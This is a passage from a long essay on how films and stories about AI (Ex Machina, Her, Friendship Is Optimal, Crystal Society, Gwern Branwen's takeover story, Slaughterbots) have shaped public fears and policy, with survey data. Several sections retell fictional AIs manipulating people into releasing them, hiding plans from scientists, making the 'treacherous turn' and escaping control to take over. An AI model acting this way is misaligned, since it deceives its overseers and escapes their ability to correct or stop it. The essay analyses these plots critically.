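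The scholars were also concerned about whom the stories depict and who writes them. The Terminator is a heavily muscled, aggressive man, and Ava in *Ex Machina* (2014) is a conventionally beautiful woman whose humanity is judged by a man. Stock pictures of robots tend to show white plastic figures with European features, which the Royal Society report connects to an old racist association between whiteness and intelligence. The University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* quotes the anthropologist Beth Singler as saying that most of these stories are "written for and by young, white men" and that this directly influences AI researchers. *Helen A'Loy and other tales of female automata* responds to Cave and Dihal by interpreting the hopes and fears they identify in terms of gender.

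The fear of a machine uprising may carry assumptions of the same kind. An essay in The Conversation traces the dominant picture of AI, as a slave facing its master, back to *R.U.R.*, whose robots take their name from a Czech word for forced labour. The Royal Society report adds that colonial powers used claims of superior intelligence to justify ruling others, and that the fear of domination by a cleverer machine may reflect this history. That may help explain why the story appeals to people in Britain and America, but it can't settle whether the danger is real, because people can fear a real danger for a bad reason.

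In Japan, people most often represent intelligent machines with Doraemon, a podgy blue robot cat who is the hero's friend. The contrast suggests that the British press uses the Terminator as much because of local taste as because of anything about the technology.

### Hopeful stories on commission

The Future of Life Institute eventually tried to supply other stories. Its Worldbuilding Competition asked teams from different fields to imagine futures in which AI turns out well. According to Scientific American, one entry has a central AI that distributes goods fairly, and another has digital nations without physical borders. The institute also ran the Blue Sky Scriptwriting Contest with Hollywood, Health & Society, a programme that works with television writers. The contest first ran in 2022 and awarded its prizes in 2023. A free course in worldbuilding was to follow.

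Javorsky argues for this work on the grounds that people can't steer toward a future they haven't imagined. That is a sensible reason to write such stories, but Yudkowsky's objection applies to them as much as to *The Terminator*, because a judge who picks a script for being hopeful learns nothing about how likely its outcome is.

Hopeful stories are also harder to sell. The Royal Society report observes that a perfect world makes a dull plot because nothing goes wrong in it. The winning Blue Sky script is set in a town where AI serves all the residents equally, but its plot begins with a murder.

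## Stories of deception and misread goals, 2010 to 2022

By the time the Future of Life Institute was giving prizes for hopeful stories about AI, other writers had spent a decade making the frightening ones more accurate. Most of the machines in their stories charm or deceive people to get what they want, or do harm by carrying out their instructions too well. Few go to war. Some of these writers built plots around the arguments of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Alex Garland, who wrote and directed the best-known film of the group, came to the subject through a book about consciousness.

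### The two tests in *Ex Machina*

Garland's *Ex Machina* opened in Britain in January 2015 and in the United States that April. Caleb (Domhnall Gleeson), a programmer at a search-engine company, wins a week with its founder, Nathan (Oscar Isaac), at his remote house and laboratory. Nathan has built a robot named Ava (Alicia Vikander) and wants Caleb to examine her.

In *Ex Machina (2014)*, Caleb expects a Turing test, in which a judge talks to a hidden machine and tries to tell whether it is human. But Ava's wiring is visible through her transparent limbs. In the Scraps from the Loft transcript, Nathan says that she would easily pass if he hid her, so the real test is whether Caleb still feels she is conscious when he can see that she's a robot. Caleb notes that playing against a chess computer shows whether it makes good moves but not whether it knows what chess is, and that talking to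 Ava has the same limitation.

At the end of the week Nathan admits he was running another test. Ava was "a rat in a maze", and to escape she needed imagination, empathy, sexuality and manipulation to make Caleb open the door. Nathan had used Caleb's search history to pick a kind man with no family and no girlfriend, and he seems to have based Ava's face on the pornography Caleb watched. Caleb has been wondering whether Ava can have real feelings for him or only simulates them. Nathan suggests she may be pretending to like him because he is useful.

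The best technical idea in *Ex Machina* is that more interviews wouldn't help Caleb tell whether the machine likes him or just needs him to think so, because it would say the same things either way. Researchers have the same worry about real systems. In *Superintelligence* (2014), which came out a year after Garland started filming, Bostrom used the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when a machine stops pretending to cooperate.

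### How Ava gets out

Ava has never left her room. She tells Caleb she would like to stand at a busy road junction and watch people. Later she asks whether someone will switch her off if she fails his test, and when he says it isn't up to him, she replies, "Why is it up to anyone?" Nathan plans to reuse her mind in the next model, which will erase her memories. As with the library machine, almost any goal would give her a reason to escape first. The last scene shows her at a junction, so she was telling the truth about at least that wish.

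Ava manipulates Caleb mainly by telling him the truth. She overloads the building's power supply to cut off the cameras, then warns him, correctly, that Nathan is a liar. Nathan also plans to wipe her memory. She can tell from Caleb's face when he is lying, and says so. She also puts on clothes for an imaginary date and tells him she wants to be with him, and this affection is the only part that seems false.

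Nathan has set the doors to lock when the power fails, so that no one can get out by cutting it. He has also hidden a battery-powered camera in Ava's room, so he knows that she and Caleb plan to leave at ten that night. But Caleb suspected that Nathan was watching and reprogrammed the locks the day before, while Nathan was drunk. When Ava cuts the power, the doors open. Kyoko, a silent servant who is also a robot, stabs Nathan, and Ava kills him. Ava then covers herself in skin from earlier models, asks Caleb to stay where he is and leaves him locked in.

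Ava in *Ex Machina* persuades a person to release her, which makes her much closer than Proteus in *Demon Seed* to the AI in Yudkowsky's AI-box conversations. She isn't a superintelligence, though, and she only has to outwit two men. Nathan wanted to know whether she could manipulate someone, and his worst mistake was to test her on a guest who could let her out. He could have measured the same skill on someone with no access to the locks.

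Viewers disagree about whether Ava is a villain. When Tangcay (2015), in *Alex Garland talks Ex Machina*, suggested that she was, Garland replied, "Actually Ava's the hero", and described her as a prisoner who was trying to escape and had reason to distrust both men. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a report for policymakers, names the film as one of the few with a subtle and rational AI, and argues that the real danger from AI is indifference rather than malice. Ava's treatment of Caleb fits that argument, because she shows no hatred of him and stops needing him. She may also prefer to leave behind the only living person who knows what she is. A prisoner can be right to escape and still be dangerous, so Garland's sympathy for Ava doesn't make the film less useful as a warning.

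### What the scientific adviser did

Garland had been arguing with a friend who believed machines could never be sentient. Looking for answers, he read *Embodiment and the Inner Life* (2010) by Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, and got the idea for the film as he read. He later sent Shanahan the script.

Shanahan is modest about his part. In Y Combinator's *Ex Machina's Scientific Advisor* (2017), a podcast interview, he recalls that the script was 95 per cent finished when he first saw it and that he corrected a few tiny things. He told Smith, in *Imperial researcher talks about his involvement in the film Ex-Machina*, that he had influenced the film mainly through the book. One correction, however, changed the script. Garland says in Scientific American's *The Inner Lives of Robots* that a reader of the script pointed out that a real Turing test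 hides the machine, so he wrote the speech about going beyond that test. He has since credited Shanahan with the correction, but Shanahan admires the speech as Garland's own and calls the idea in it the Garland test.

In Ex Machina, Ava smiles to herself as she leaves the house. Murray Shanahan, a scientific adviser on the film, told its director, Alex Garland, to cut the smile because it was too human, but Garland kept it. Shanahan thinks Garland sees the smile as evidence of a mind like ours, since nobody is there to see it. The published script also includes a direction to show Ava's view of the world as she talks to the helicopter pilot, an "utterly alien" view made up of waveforms and facial-recognition data. The film-makers tried a version of this in an early cut and dropped it. Both decisions made Ava seem more like a person, and they encourage the familiar assumption that the danger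 comes from consciousness.

Garland didn't intend the film as a warning about losing control of AI. When Scientific American suggested that reading, he said that people shouldn't try to control a sentient machine, because it would have rights. For the same reason, he was uneasy about the open letter of January 2015, which called for AI systems that do what people want. He also suspected that the recent run of AI films had more to do with anxiety about surveillance than with AI.

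### *Her*, *Transcendence* and a warning from four scientists

Spike Jonze's *Her* (2013) is also about a lonely man who falls for a machine. ScriptPhD, a website about science in entertainment, compares the two films' themes and reliance on dialogue. Theodore (Joaquin Phoenix), who writes other people's letters for a living, buys an operating system that names itself Samantha (voiced by Scarlett Johansson). Unlike Ava, Samantha appears to return the man's love. When Theodore asks, she admits that she is also talking to 8,316 other people and is in love with 641 of them. She and the other operating systems improve so quickly that they lose interest in human life and leave together for somewhere people can't follow.

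Nobody in *Her* tries to contain the machines, and they harm no one except by leaving. The film depicts Good's idea of rapid self-improvement without a war, but people are left dependent and grieving. In a ten-year retrospective on *Ex Machina*, InBetweenDrafts argues that the most dangerous AI is one that tells people what they want to hear, and describes Ava as a much less hopeful version of *Her*. The argument seems right about the chatbots people now use, which can flatter them without planning an escape.

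Wally Pfister's *Transcendence* (2014) is closer to the older stories. Extremists who oppose AI shoot the researcher Will Caster (Johnny Depp) with a radioactive bullet. Before he dies, his wife and a friend copy his mind into a computer, and she connects it to the internet at its request. It makes a fortune on the financial markets, moves to a desert town and cures sick people with microscopic machines that also let it control them. The government and the extremists destroy it with a virus that cripples much of the world's technology, and the ending suggests that it really was Will and meant well. The machine gains power mostly by giving people things they want, but the film is mainly about whether a copied mind is the same person. Garland told the NZ Herald that some of the people putting enormous sums into AI research openly hope to upload themselves this way.

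On the opening weekend of *Transcendence* in April 2014, Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014) in the Huffington Post. The Independent published a British version, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, on 1 May. The four began with the film and warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be the worst mistake in history. They then discussed Good's argument about self-improving machines, adding that events might unfold differently than in the film. They wrote that the effect of AI depends in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on whether it can be controlled at all.

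They compared the situation to a message from a superior alien civilization that expects to arrive in a few decades. Nobody would just reply that we'd leave the lights on, they wrote, yet only a few non-profit institutes, of which they named four, were doing serious research on the risks of AI. One was the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, whose *Complacency in the face of AI risk* notes that Hawking, Russell and Tegmark were its advisers, and Tegmark had just helped to found another, the Future of Life Institute. The article was therefore partly an appeal for their own field, though that doesn't make the complaint untrue.

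The release of *Transcendence*, starring Johnny Depp, gave Stephen Hawking and three other eminent scientists an occasion for their article about AI. The film's plot doesn't help their case, since the characters who fear AI are murderers and may well be wrong about Will, the character Depp plays. The article did get people discussing the subject, at least briefly, though Hawking's name would have attracted reporters without Depp's. Writers who passed on the warning added other fictional AIs. TechRadar illustrated *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control* with a picture of a friendly AI from a video game, and one blogger shared the warning under the title *We should take Skynet seriously*. In a short essay, *A Difficult Topic*, Bostrom (2015) called it bizarre that so many people want to talk about science fiction when machine intelligence comes up, although the four scientists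 had invited them to do so the year before.

### What people owe to software

The American science fiction writer Ted Chiang devoted a 2010 novella, *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, to the subject of Garland's remark about rights. In it, a company sells digients, childlike artificial minds that live in a virtual world and learn from the people who raise them. Ana, a former zookeeper, trains them. Customers tire of them, the company closes and most owners suspend theirs. Ana and a few others keep raising theirs for years, even after the virtual world becomes obsolete and the digients need an expensive conversion to run anywhere else.

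A company that sells sexual companions offers to pay for the conversion in return for copies of the digients, which it will alter to make them devoted to their buyers. The alteration would be a kind of perfect alignment, and Chiang makes it disturbing in a story where the only harm is what people do to software. Ana has to decide whether a digient who agrees to it is old enough to consent.

Chiang also rejects a sudden leap to superintelligence. Another firm wants an obedient, superhuman product, but Ana realises that a mind needs twenty years of experience to gain twenty years' worth of common sense. Language models have since learned to hold a conversation after months of training on text, which suggests she was wrong about the speed. But people wrote that text over a very long time, so the novella may be closer to right than it seems.

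### Ponies, a crystal and a paperclip

*Friendship Is Optimal* (2012) is fan fiction based on the children's cartoon *My Little Pony*. Its author, who uses the name Iceman, had help from readers of LessWrong, the forum on reasoning and AI that Yudkowsky founded, and thanked them in an announcement there. In the story, Hanna, the head of a games studio, builds an AI called Princess Celestia to run the cartoon's official online game. According to the blurb in Shortform's *Friendship is Optimal*, Celestia's single basic drive is to satisfy everybody's values through friendship and ponies, and the process will be "completely consensual".

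Celestia concludes that it can satisfy people best if they live inside the game, and learns to copy their minds into it. Hanna's rules require each person's agreement, so Celestia uses its intelligence to obtain it. According to TV Tropes, a website where fans analyse fiction, it comes to understand people well enough to arrange events so that almost anyone would say yes. Most of humanity does, and civilisation collapses for lack of people. One of the fan sequels described on TV Tropes' *Friendship Is Optimal* page is set in this collapse. The machine then turns the rest of the planet, and eventually much else, into computers to run the game. As with Prime Intellect, creatures outside the programmer's definition of a human get no protection.

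The story dramatises a goal that is almost right. Unlike most fictional machines, Celestia attends to what each person values, and the people inside the game are happy. The story also shows why adding a rule is a weak safeguard, because a very capable machine will look for the easiest way to satisfy the rule's wording. One admirer, in a forum post also called *Friendship is Optimal*, sees it as a perfect example of getting the design very slightly wrong, and is horrified that the machine creates new minds just to keep others content. TV Tropes reports that some readers needed to be told the story was horror, not wish fulfilment. Their reaction supports the story's point, since a machine like Celestia would win by offering something many sensible people want.

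In Max Harms's novel *Crystal Society* (2016), several minds with different goals share a robot named Socrates and bid against one another to control it. The narrator, Face, wants people to know and admire it, while others want knowledge, safety or power. The minds cooperate to hide their plans from the scientists because they all need the robot free and running. Their cooperation illustrates instrumental convergence, since they openly disagree about everything else. Harms also distinguishes wanting people's esteem from caring about them. Face studies human feelings closely and becomes charming, but only to get what it wants.

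The essayist Gwern Branwen published "It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World" on his website in March 2022. The title recalls both Clippy, the cartoon paperclip that offered unwanted help in Microsoft Office, and Bostrom's paperclip machine. In the story, a researcher at a large technology company leaves an ordinary training run going. It produces a system that pursues a reward signal and has been trained on a lot of writing about AI disasters. The system considers that it might be the kind of machine those stories describe and works out what such a machine would do. It then spreads beyond its makers' control and defeats humanity.

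Branwen wanted to show that a sudden takeover needs no magical invention, so he linked the steps of the plot to published machine-learning research. The story dramatises reward-seeking and the unplanned abilities that come with greater scale. Branwen also imagined an AI that learns from stories about AI, whereas everyone else discussed so far worried about what people learn from them.

### Smaller audiences

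*Her*, *Transcendence* and *Ex Machina* each earned between $23 million and $26 million in the United States and Canada. That was about three million tickets per film, a small fraction of what *Terminator 2* had sold. *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, in which a peacekeeping program decides to exterminate humanity, reached American cinemas three weeks after *Ex Machina*. It earned $1.4 billion worldwide, about 37 times as much as *Ex Machina*.

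Garland partly chose a small audience for *Ex Machina*. He told Scientific American that making the film at the intellectual level he wanted meant making it cheaply, and it cost only $15 million. Universal released it in Britain but declined to do so in America, where the smaller distributor A24 took it on. The website We Got This Covered soon called it one of the year's biggest art-house successes. *Transcendence* cost at least $100 million and had a much bigger star and less accurate science, but it did no better in North America, so accuracy can't be the whole explanation for small audiences.

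At a festival in Texas in March 2015, users of the dating app Tinder matched with a profile for Ava that used photographs of Vikander, and chatted with it until it sent them to an advertisement for the film. Shanahan says Ava's image has become iconic and turns up everywhere. So the most careful film of the period also added a beautiful robot to the pictures newspapers print.

The prose reached even fewer people. Chiang probably had the most readers of the four writers, since his novella won a Hugo and he reprinted it in his widely praised collection *Exhalation* (2019). *Friendship Is Optimal* and Branwen's story are free online, where they circulated mainly among cartoon fans and people already interested in AI. Those readers included researchers, whose opinions may matter disproportionately. But stories that mostly reach people who already know the argument can do little for public understanding.

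### Can a story support the argument it was built on?

Branwen chose each event in his story because it leads to the next, so the disaster at the end isn't evidence of how likely a disaster is. Yudkowsky's argument against fictional evidence applies in full. The research Branwen links to can make a single step more believable, but Yudkowsky's objection to plots that combine many guesses still applies. Because the links look like the references in a scientific paper, readers may trust the story more than they should.

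Such a story can still answer the narrower claim, sometimes made by sceptics, that nobody can explain how software on a company's computers could become a danger to everyone. To do so, it must be coherent, and each step must survive inspection. *AI 2027*, a forecast in story form, later attempted the same thing at greater length. Writing the plot also forces an author to work out consequences that a general argument can skip. For example, an author who gives a brilliant persuader the plausible safety rule "get people's consent" has to describe how it would talk people into consenting.

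Chiang's and Branwen's stories show the limits of fiction as a guide to AI. In Chiang's story a mind takes decades to mature, while in Branwen's it outgrows its makers almost at once. Both are convincing to read, but they can't both be right about how machines learn. A reader may find one more absorbing because of how it is written, which doesn't make it more accurate.

Iceman no longer accepts part of the theory. In *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023), Iceman argues against the idea that training will give an AI a hidden goal different from the one it was trained on. Modern systems learn by repeated small adjustments to the whole network, and Iceman sees no reason why these should produce a separate agent inside it. Celestia, however, pursues exactly the goal that Hanna wrote, so the danger described in the story could be real even if Iceman is right about training. Iceman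 is still proud of *Friendship is Optimal* and calls it a great setting for other people's stories.

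## Campaigners, officials and killer-robot films, 2012 to 2024

Unlike Iceman and Branwen, who wrote mostly for people who already cared about AI, the campaigners who wanted a treaty against autonomous weapons had to persuade governments, while newspapers illustrated the subject with pictures of the Terminator. In November 2012, Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, a report calling for a ban, and the Pentagon issued its first policy on such weapons two days later. Over the next twelve years, generals, diplomats and a president's aide brought up films when they talked about AI. These mentions are easy to document, but it is much harder to show that a film changed any official's decision.

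### Campaigners who tried to avoid the Terminator

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, interviewed leading advocates and observed the main events of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016). Human Rights Watch led the coalition, which launched in April 2013. Scholars had often claimed that popular culture influences world politics but had rarely tested this by observing the people involved.

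She had already argued in Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014) that real military robots, not films, had moved the campaigners to act. They saw these robots as taking people out of decisions about whom to attack. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who co-founded the scientists' group that first raised the alarm, doubted that a robot could tell a soldier from a civilian, as the laws of war require.

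By Carpenter's account, fiction held the campaign back. When Sharkey's group first asked disarmament organizations for help, the organizations refused because they worried that people would see the issue as science fiction. This is the clearest case in the campaign's history of films affecting a decision.

Once formed, the coalition adopted the phrase "killer robots" but tried to drop the rest of the imagery. Its mascot was a friendly robot called David Wreckham, and its coordinator, Mary Wareham, repeatedly told journalists that she wasn't talking about the Terminator. In May 2014, governments and experts met at the United Nations in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons. Carpenter heard no campaigner mention RoboCop or the Terminator in the debate. The speakers who mentioned them, she writes, wanted to dismiss the campaign as hype. One expert opened his slides with a picture from *Terminator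 2* and promised to be objective rather than demonize the weapons.

Opponents continued to blame activists for the imagery. *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons*, an essay on former State Department official Christopher Ford's website, New Paradigms Forum, complains that policy debates "have to struggle through endless Terminator tropes".

Carpenter's defence of the campaigners is mostly convincing but a little generous. Her 2016 study cites two pieces by Wareham from the months before the Geneva meeting, "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots". Campaigners also had a good reason to tell an interviewer that films hadn't influenced them, and people don't always remember where a fear came from.

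Her other main idea is that shared references make it easier for hostile groups to talk. In January 2013 Tom Malinowski, then the Washington director of Human Rights Watch, made a satirical video with Terminator imagery and posted it on the legal blog Lawfare during an argument with writers who opposed an early ban. In Duck of Minerva's *Friday Nerd Blegging* (2013), Carpenter suggested that such jokes ease tension and remind people who disagree about the stakes that they are all nerds together. The 2016 study took up this idea.

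*Science fiction helps us deal with science fact*, an article in The Conversation, cited research from the previous year, apparently Carpenter's, showing that the Terminator was a good way to get people engaged in policy on killer robots. That claim is about attention, and people drawn in by the same film can still oppose each other's treaty proposals.

Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's 2012 policy, thought that films mattered more than this. In his 2018 book, quoted by the Estonian research centre ICDS (2018), he writes that he is "continually struck" by how much the *Terminator* films influence the debate, and wonders whether people would fear these weapons without them. Carpenter (2013), in *Beyond Robopocalypticism*, had suggested that the influence runs the other way. Hollywood offers many kinds of robot, some admirable, so she suspected that the uprising story had become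 prominent because people were already uneasy about machines that kill. A survey experiment that she and Kevin Young described for Good Authority gives this view some support, at least for people who aren't devoted science fiction fans.

### *Slaughterbots*

In November 2017 the campaign hosted the launch of *Slaughterbots*, a frightening film of just under eight minutes made to support a ban. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell produced it with the Future of Life Institute.

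*Slaughterbots* opens with a product launch, where a chief executive shows an applauding audience a drone that fits in his palm. It recognises a face, flies at its target and fires a small explosive charge into the head of a dummy. He points to his own head as he promises that buyers can "target an evil ideology, right where it starts" (quoted in Business Insider). News broadcasts then report that unknown attackers have used such drones to kill politicians in the US Capitol. Later, swarms kill students who had shared a video about corruption, and nobody can tell who sent the drones. At the end Russell appears as himself and warns that the technology already exists.

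The drones in *Slaughterbots* kill the people they are sent to kill and never rebel or misread an order, so the film is almost purely about a weapon that works as designed. It is also a scenario story whose imitation news reports make it look more factual than *The Terminator*. If Green and Brock's finding about labels also applies to video, telling viewers that the reports are invented may do little to weaken the film's effect.

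Cussins (2017) reported in *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN* that Russell presented *Slaughterbots* in Geneva at a campaign event during a week of UN talks among more than 70 countries. The chairman of the talks, the Indian ambassador Amandeep Gill, told people there that "the robots are not taking over the world" and that humans were still in charge. Digital Trends contrasted his remark with Russell's warning. The remark is a fair answer to Skynet, but it doesn't address *Slaughterbots*, in which humans are in charge of the drones throughout.

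Scharre replied more carefully in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that December. He argued that the plot depends on several doubtful assumptions: that governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction and then fail to keep them from terrorists, that the terrorists could coordinate huge attacks, and that nobody would have found an effective defence. This resembles Yudkowsky's objection to plots that combine many guesses. Russell and three colleagues answered in the same magazine a month later, defending the film's picture of the danger.

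Part of the dispute was about what a treaty can do. Max Tegmark of the institute told Cussins that the ban on biological weapons had created a powerful stigma and that, although some countries cheated, there are almost no bioterror attacks today. This is a reasonable but imperfect precedent for a ban that some countries break. Armies have a reason to avoid using a disease because it can infect the people who release it, but a drone that recognises faces would appeal to armies because it is selective.

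*Stuart Russell Works with Future of Life Institute* (2017), published by Russell's research centre, CHAI, reported that the film had prompted discussions at major think tanks. It named the Center for a New American Security, where Scharre worked, so at least some of the discussion was critical. In *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI Unless UN Acts* (2021), the Future of Life Institute claimed more than 70 million views for the film. That is more than the number of tickets *Terminator 2* sold in the United States and Canada, though a view can last only a few seconds and one person can account for several.

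There is much less sign of an effect on governments. The 2017 talks ended with a report calling for further discussion, according to Common Dreams (2017). This wasn't a fair test, because the film was only a few days old and the talks had been planned since 2016. The institute released the sequel, *if human: kill()*, in November 2021, just before a conference at which governments could have agreed to negotiate a treaty but didn't. The forum works by consensus, so a few countries that want to keep their options open can block negotiations, even if many people have seen the films.

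In December 2024, 166 countries voted in the UN General Assembly for more talks on autonomous weapons, but there was still no treaty. Many of these countries had supported restrictions for years, and no government appears to have credited *Slaughterbots* with changing its position. The film may have helped set the agenda, as *WarGames* did, by keeping attention on the subject between meetings, but nobody has measured this.

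### The Terminator conundrum

Meanwhile, military officials had adopted the image that campaigners were trying to avoid. In January 2016 General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the second most senior officer in the US armed forces, spoke at the Brookings Institution in Washington. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, he said that the military could already build driverless vehicles for air, land and sea, which raised the question of whether to let them attack on their own. He called this the "Terminator conundrum". He asked what would happen when a machine with artificial intelligence could kill, and how people would know what was in its mind.

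Selva used the phrase to argue for restraint. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Pentagon is worrying about Terminator coming true*, he warns against designing systems that "absolve humans of the decision" to use force, and wants that limit to stay very clear. He also says that a robot able to make such a decision already exists, though it is "not terribly good". Selva returned to the subject that August, and Garamone (2016) opened the Pentagon's own news story by suggesting that the idea behind the films might not be so far-fetched.

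Selva's phrase shows that a senior officer found the film useful for explaining a problem. The policy was already in place in the Pentagon's directive of November 2012, which required commanders to keep "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and made new autonomous weapons go through a special review, but didn't forbid them. *US Won't Use 'Terminator' That Makes Lethal Decisions* (2016) is therefore too strong a headline. Selva said that humans would always be part of the equation, which could mean approving each shot or merely sending the machine into battle.

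Robert Work, then the deputy secretary of defense, used the same film to make a different point. He asked how the United States should respond if rival countries "go to Terminators" and the machines make faster decisions, even bad ones. Work was worried that China or Russia might build such machines first, whereas Selva was worried that Americans might regret building them. The two men can't both have taken their positions from the film, since they used it to raise different worries. Each probably chose it because everyone in the room had seen it.

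Reynolds (2023), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine about nuclear weapons and other threats to humanity, takes such remarks more seriously. He argues that at least some American defence officials use science fiction as a starting point for thinking about AI, as well as to explain it. He cites Lieutenant General John Shanahan, who told Congress that people had to believe military AI was "real and not just science fiction". In Reynolds's view, asking who will have Terminators first encourages people to think that a country becomes safer by developing weapons faster. It also distracts them from less dramatic software that already helps to choose targets. One of his examples is Palantir's claim that Ukraine was using its software this way.

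The warning about distraction is sound. For now, AI in war is more likely to involve a person at a desk approving targets that a computer has suggested, which nobody does in the first two *Terminator* films. Reynolds is less persuasive on how far fiction shapes military thinking, since his evidence is mainly what officials said in public. If *The Terminator* had much influence on what the Pentagon bought, one would expect more robots among its purchases, but the two real programmes he names, Project Maven and Joint All-Domain Command and Control, are both about collecting and processing data.

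Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* that the reprogrammed robot in the second Terminator film (1991) protects people, obeys human commands and uses force with superhuman precision. American statements to the UN talks between 2014 and 2022 described autonomous weapons in much the same way, as machines that could guard people, carry out commanders' intentions and hit targets more accurately. The resemblance is striking, but it doesn't show that anyone at the State Department had the film in mind, since arms makers promised greater accuracy long before it came out.

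Armed forces have also commissioned fiction. In 2016 the US Marine Corps published stories about future wars, written by service members with help from professional authors, and by 2020 the French armed forces ministry had recruited a team of science fiction writers to imagine threats. Reynolds accepts that invented scenarios can help analysts escape fixed ways of thinking. Commissioning several stories is safer than relying on the one film everybody knows, because planners can compare the stories and throw out the bad ones.

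### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

The best-known recent claim linking a film to AI policy is about President Biden, who signed an executive order on 30 October 2023 requiring leading AI developers to share safety test results with the government. Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order*, reported for the Associated Press that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* one weekend at Camp David. Their source, deputy White House chief of staff Bruce Reed, watched it with him and said that if Biden hadn't already been worried about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about" in the film.

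At the start of the film, a Russian submarine's instruments show an enemy that isn't there. The crew fires a torpedo, which turns back and sinks the submarine. The cause is the Entity, an AI that has escaped human control. It gets into intelligence agencies and banks, and can alter anything on a screen, so officials copy their records onto paper. It also imitates a colleague's voice to misdirect the hero, Ethan Hunt (Tom Cruise). Most governments want to capture the Entity for themselves, but Hunt wants to destroy it.

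The Entity is closer to Biden's worries than Skynet is. Reed said the president had seen fake AI images of himself and his dog, and had heard software clone a voice from three seconds of speech. Labelling and watermarking AI output became part of the order, and Boak and O'Brien connect the president's interest in them to these experiences, not to the film. Biden also worried about scammers phoning older people in a relative's voice.

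Other journalists repeated the story in stronger terms. Fortune (2023) wrote that the Entity "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order. *Biden Got Freaked Out About AI and National Security* (2023) said the screening "particularly" alarmed him. The A.V. Club's headline, *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission*, presented the film as the start of his interest. Reed's sentence rules out that last version, because in it Reed assumed that Biden was already worried.

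The dates also make it very unlikely that Biden's staff started their work on AI because of *Dead Reckoning*, which didn't reach American cinemas until 12 July 2023. Biden and his chief of staff, Jeff Zients, had put Reed in charge of AI strategy by that spring, according to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*. In June, Biden told campaigners at a meeting on AI in San Francisco to take as long as they needed. On 21 July, nine days after the film's release, the White House announced that seven companies had made voluntary safety commitments and that it was already developing an executive order.

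The White House had plenty of other reasons to act. ChatGPT had made AI a public issue within months. Biden thought the government had been late to deal with social media and told Zients that it couldn't move at its normal pace this time. His cabinet and his science advisers had each discussed AI at two meetings. Labour and civil rights groups were pressing him about discrimination and police use of AI. The European Union was finishing its own law, Congress was still at an early stage, and Britain was due to hold a summit on AI safety that week.

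The order reflects this mixture, covering privacy, civil rights, consumers, workers and scientific research as well as safety tests. Three months later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) lists most of the same aims. A film about a rogue AI could explain an interest in safety tests, but it could hardly explain the order's other concerns.

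*Dead Reckoning* plausibly made Biden more worried, although this rests on the word of one aide, who may have been half joking. The film is less likely to have influenced the order, because the decision to act on AI had probably already been made when he saw it. Reagan, by contrast, asked his question about *WarGames* before officials began to rewrite their policy.

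## What surveys say about viewers and their fears, 2016 to 2025

The story about Biden and *Dead Reckoning* concerns one viewer, while surveys cover thousands of people. But pollsters have usually asked either what people watch or what they fear about AI. The few researchers who asked about both found weaker and odder links between the two than complaints about the Terminator would suggest.

### Who has seen the films

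Most Americans have seen at least one film about dangerous AI. In CBS News' April 2016 *60 Minutes/Vanity Fair poll* on AI, only 19 per cent of respondents had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot* (2004), according to *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021). Many of the others may have seen just one such film once, years before, so the figure measures how many people the films have reached, not how much people watch them.

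In two surveys, fewer than half of the people asked said they had learned about AI from entertainment. Kelley and colleagues surveyed 10,005 people online in eight countries in July 2019 and asked those who had heard of AI where they had learned about it in the past year. The most common answers were social media (45 per cent), television reports (42 per cent) and films or television shows (40 per cent). Only 13 per cent mentioned using products that contain AI. When Nader and colleagues surveyed 1,222 Americans in spring 2020, 560 named entertainment as a source and 572 named the news.

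The investment firm Blumberg Capital (2019) reported a higher figure, 58 per cent, but it combined films and television with social media, so fiction's share could be much smaller. Most of Nader and colleagues' respondents had more than one source, so few can have depended on fiction alone, and fiction should have the most influence on people who do.

Some pollsters have asked people what they think of the films themselves. In April 2023, Morning Consult (2023) asked adults whether they had a favourable view of *Her*, *Ex Machina* and *M3GAN*, a horror film about a robot doll. The answers measure the films' popularity, and people can enjoy a film without fearing the technology in it.

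### The first thing that comes to mind

A better way to find out what impression films have left on people is to ask them about AI without mentioning films. In March 2020, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues asked a representative sample of 1,936 American adults an open question about the first thing they think of when they think about AI (*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, 2022).

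About one in ten (203 people) mentioned science fiction. The most common example was the Terminator or Skynet, which 35 people mentioned, less than 2 per cent of the sample and fewer than the 45 who mentioned Amazon's Alexa. Another 15 mentioned *I, Robot* or its star, Will Smith, 12 mentioned Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* and 10 mentioned HAL or *2001*.

The most common answer by far was robots, given by 554 people (29 per cent). When Nader and colleagues asked for a single word, 37 per cent answered robots or androids. The films' main influence may have been to make people associate AI with robots, since most of the AI that people used in 2020 had no body. But people also know robots from factories and toy shops, so nobody can trace the answer to films with any confidence. The short answers are also ambiguous, because someone who writes "robots" may be picturing the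 Terminator or a robot vacuum cleaner.

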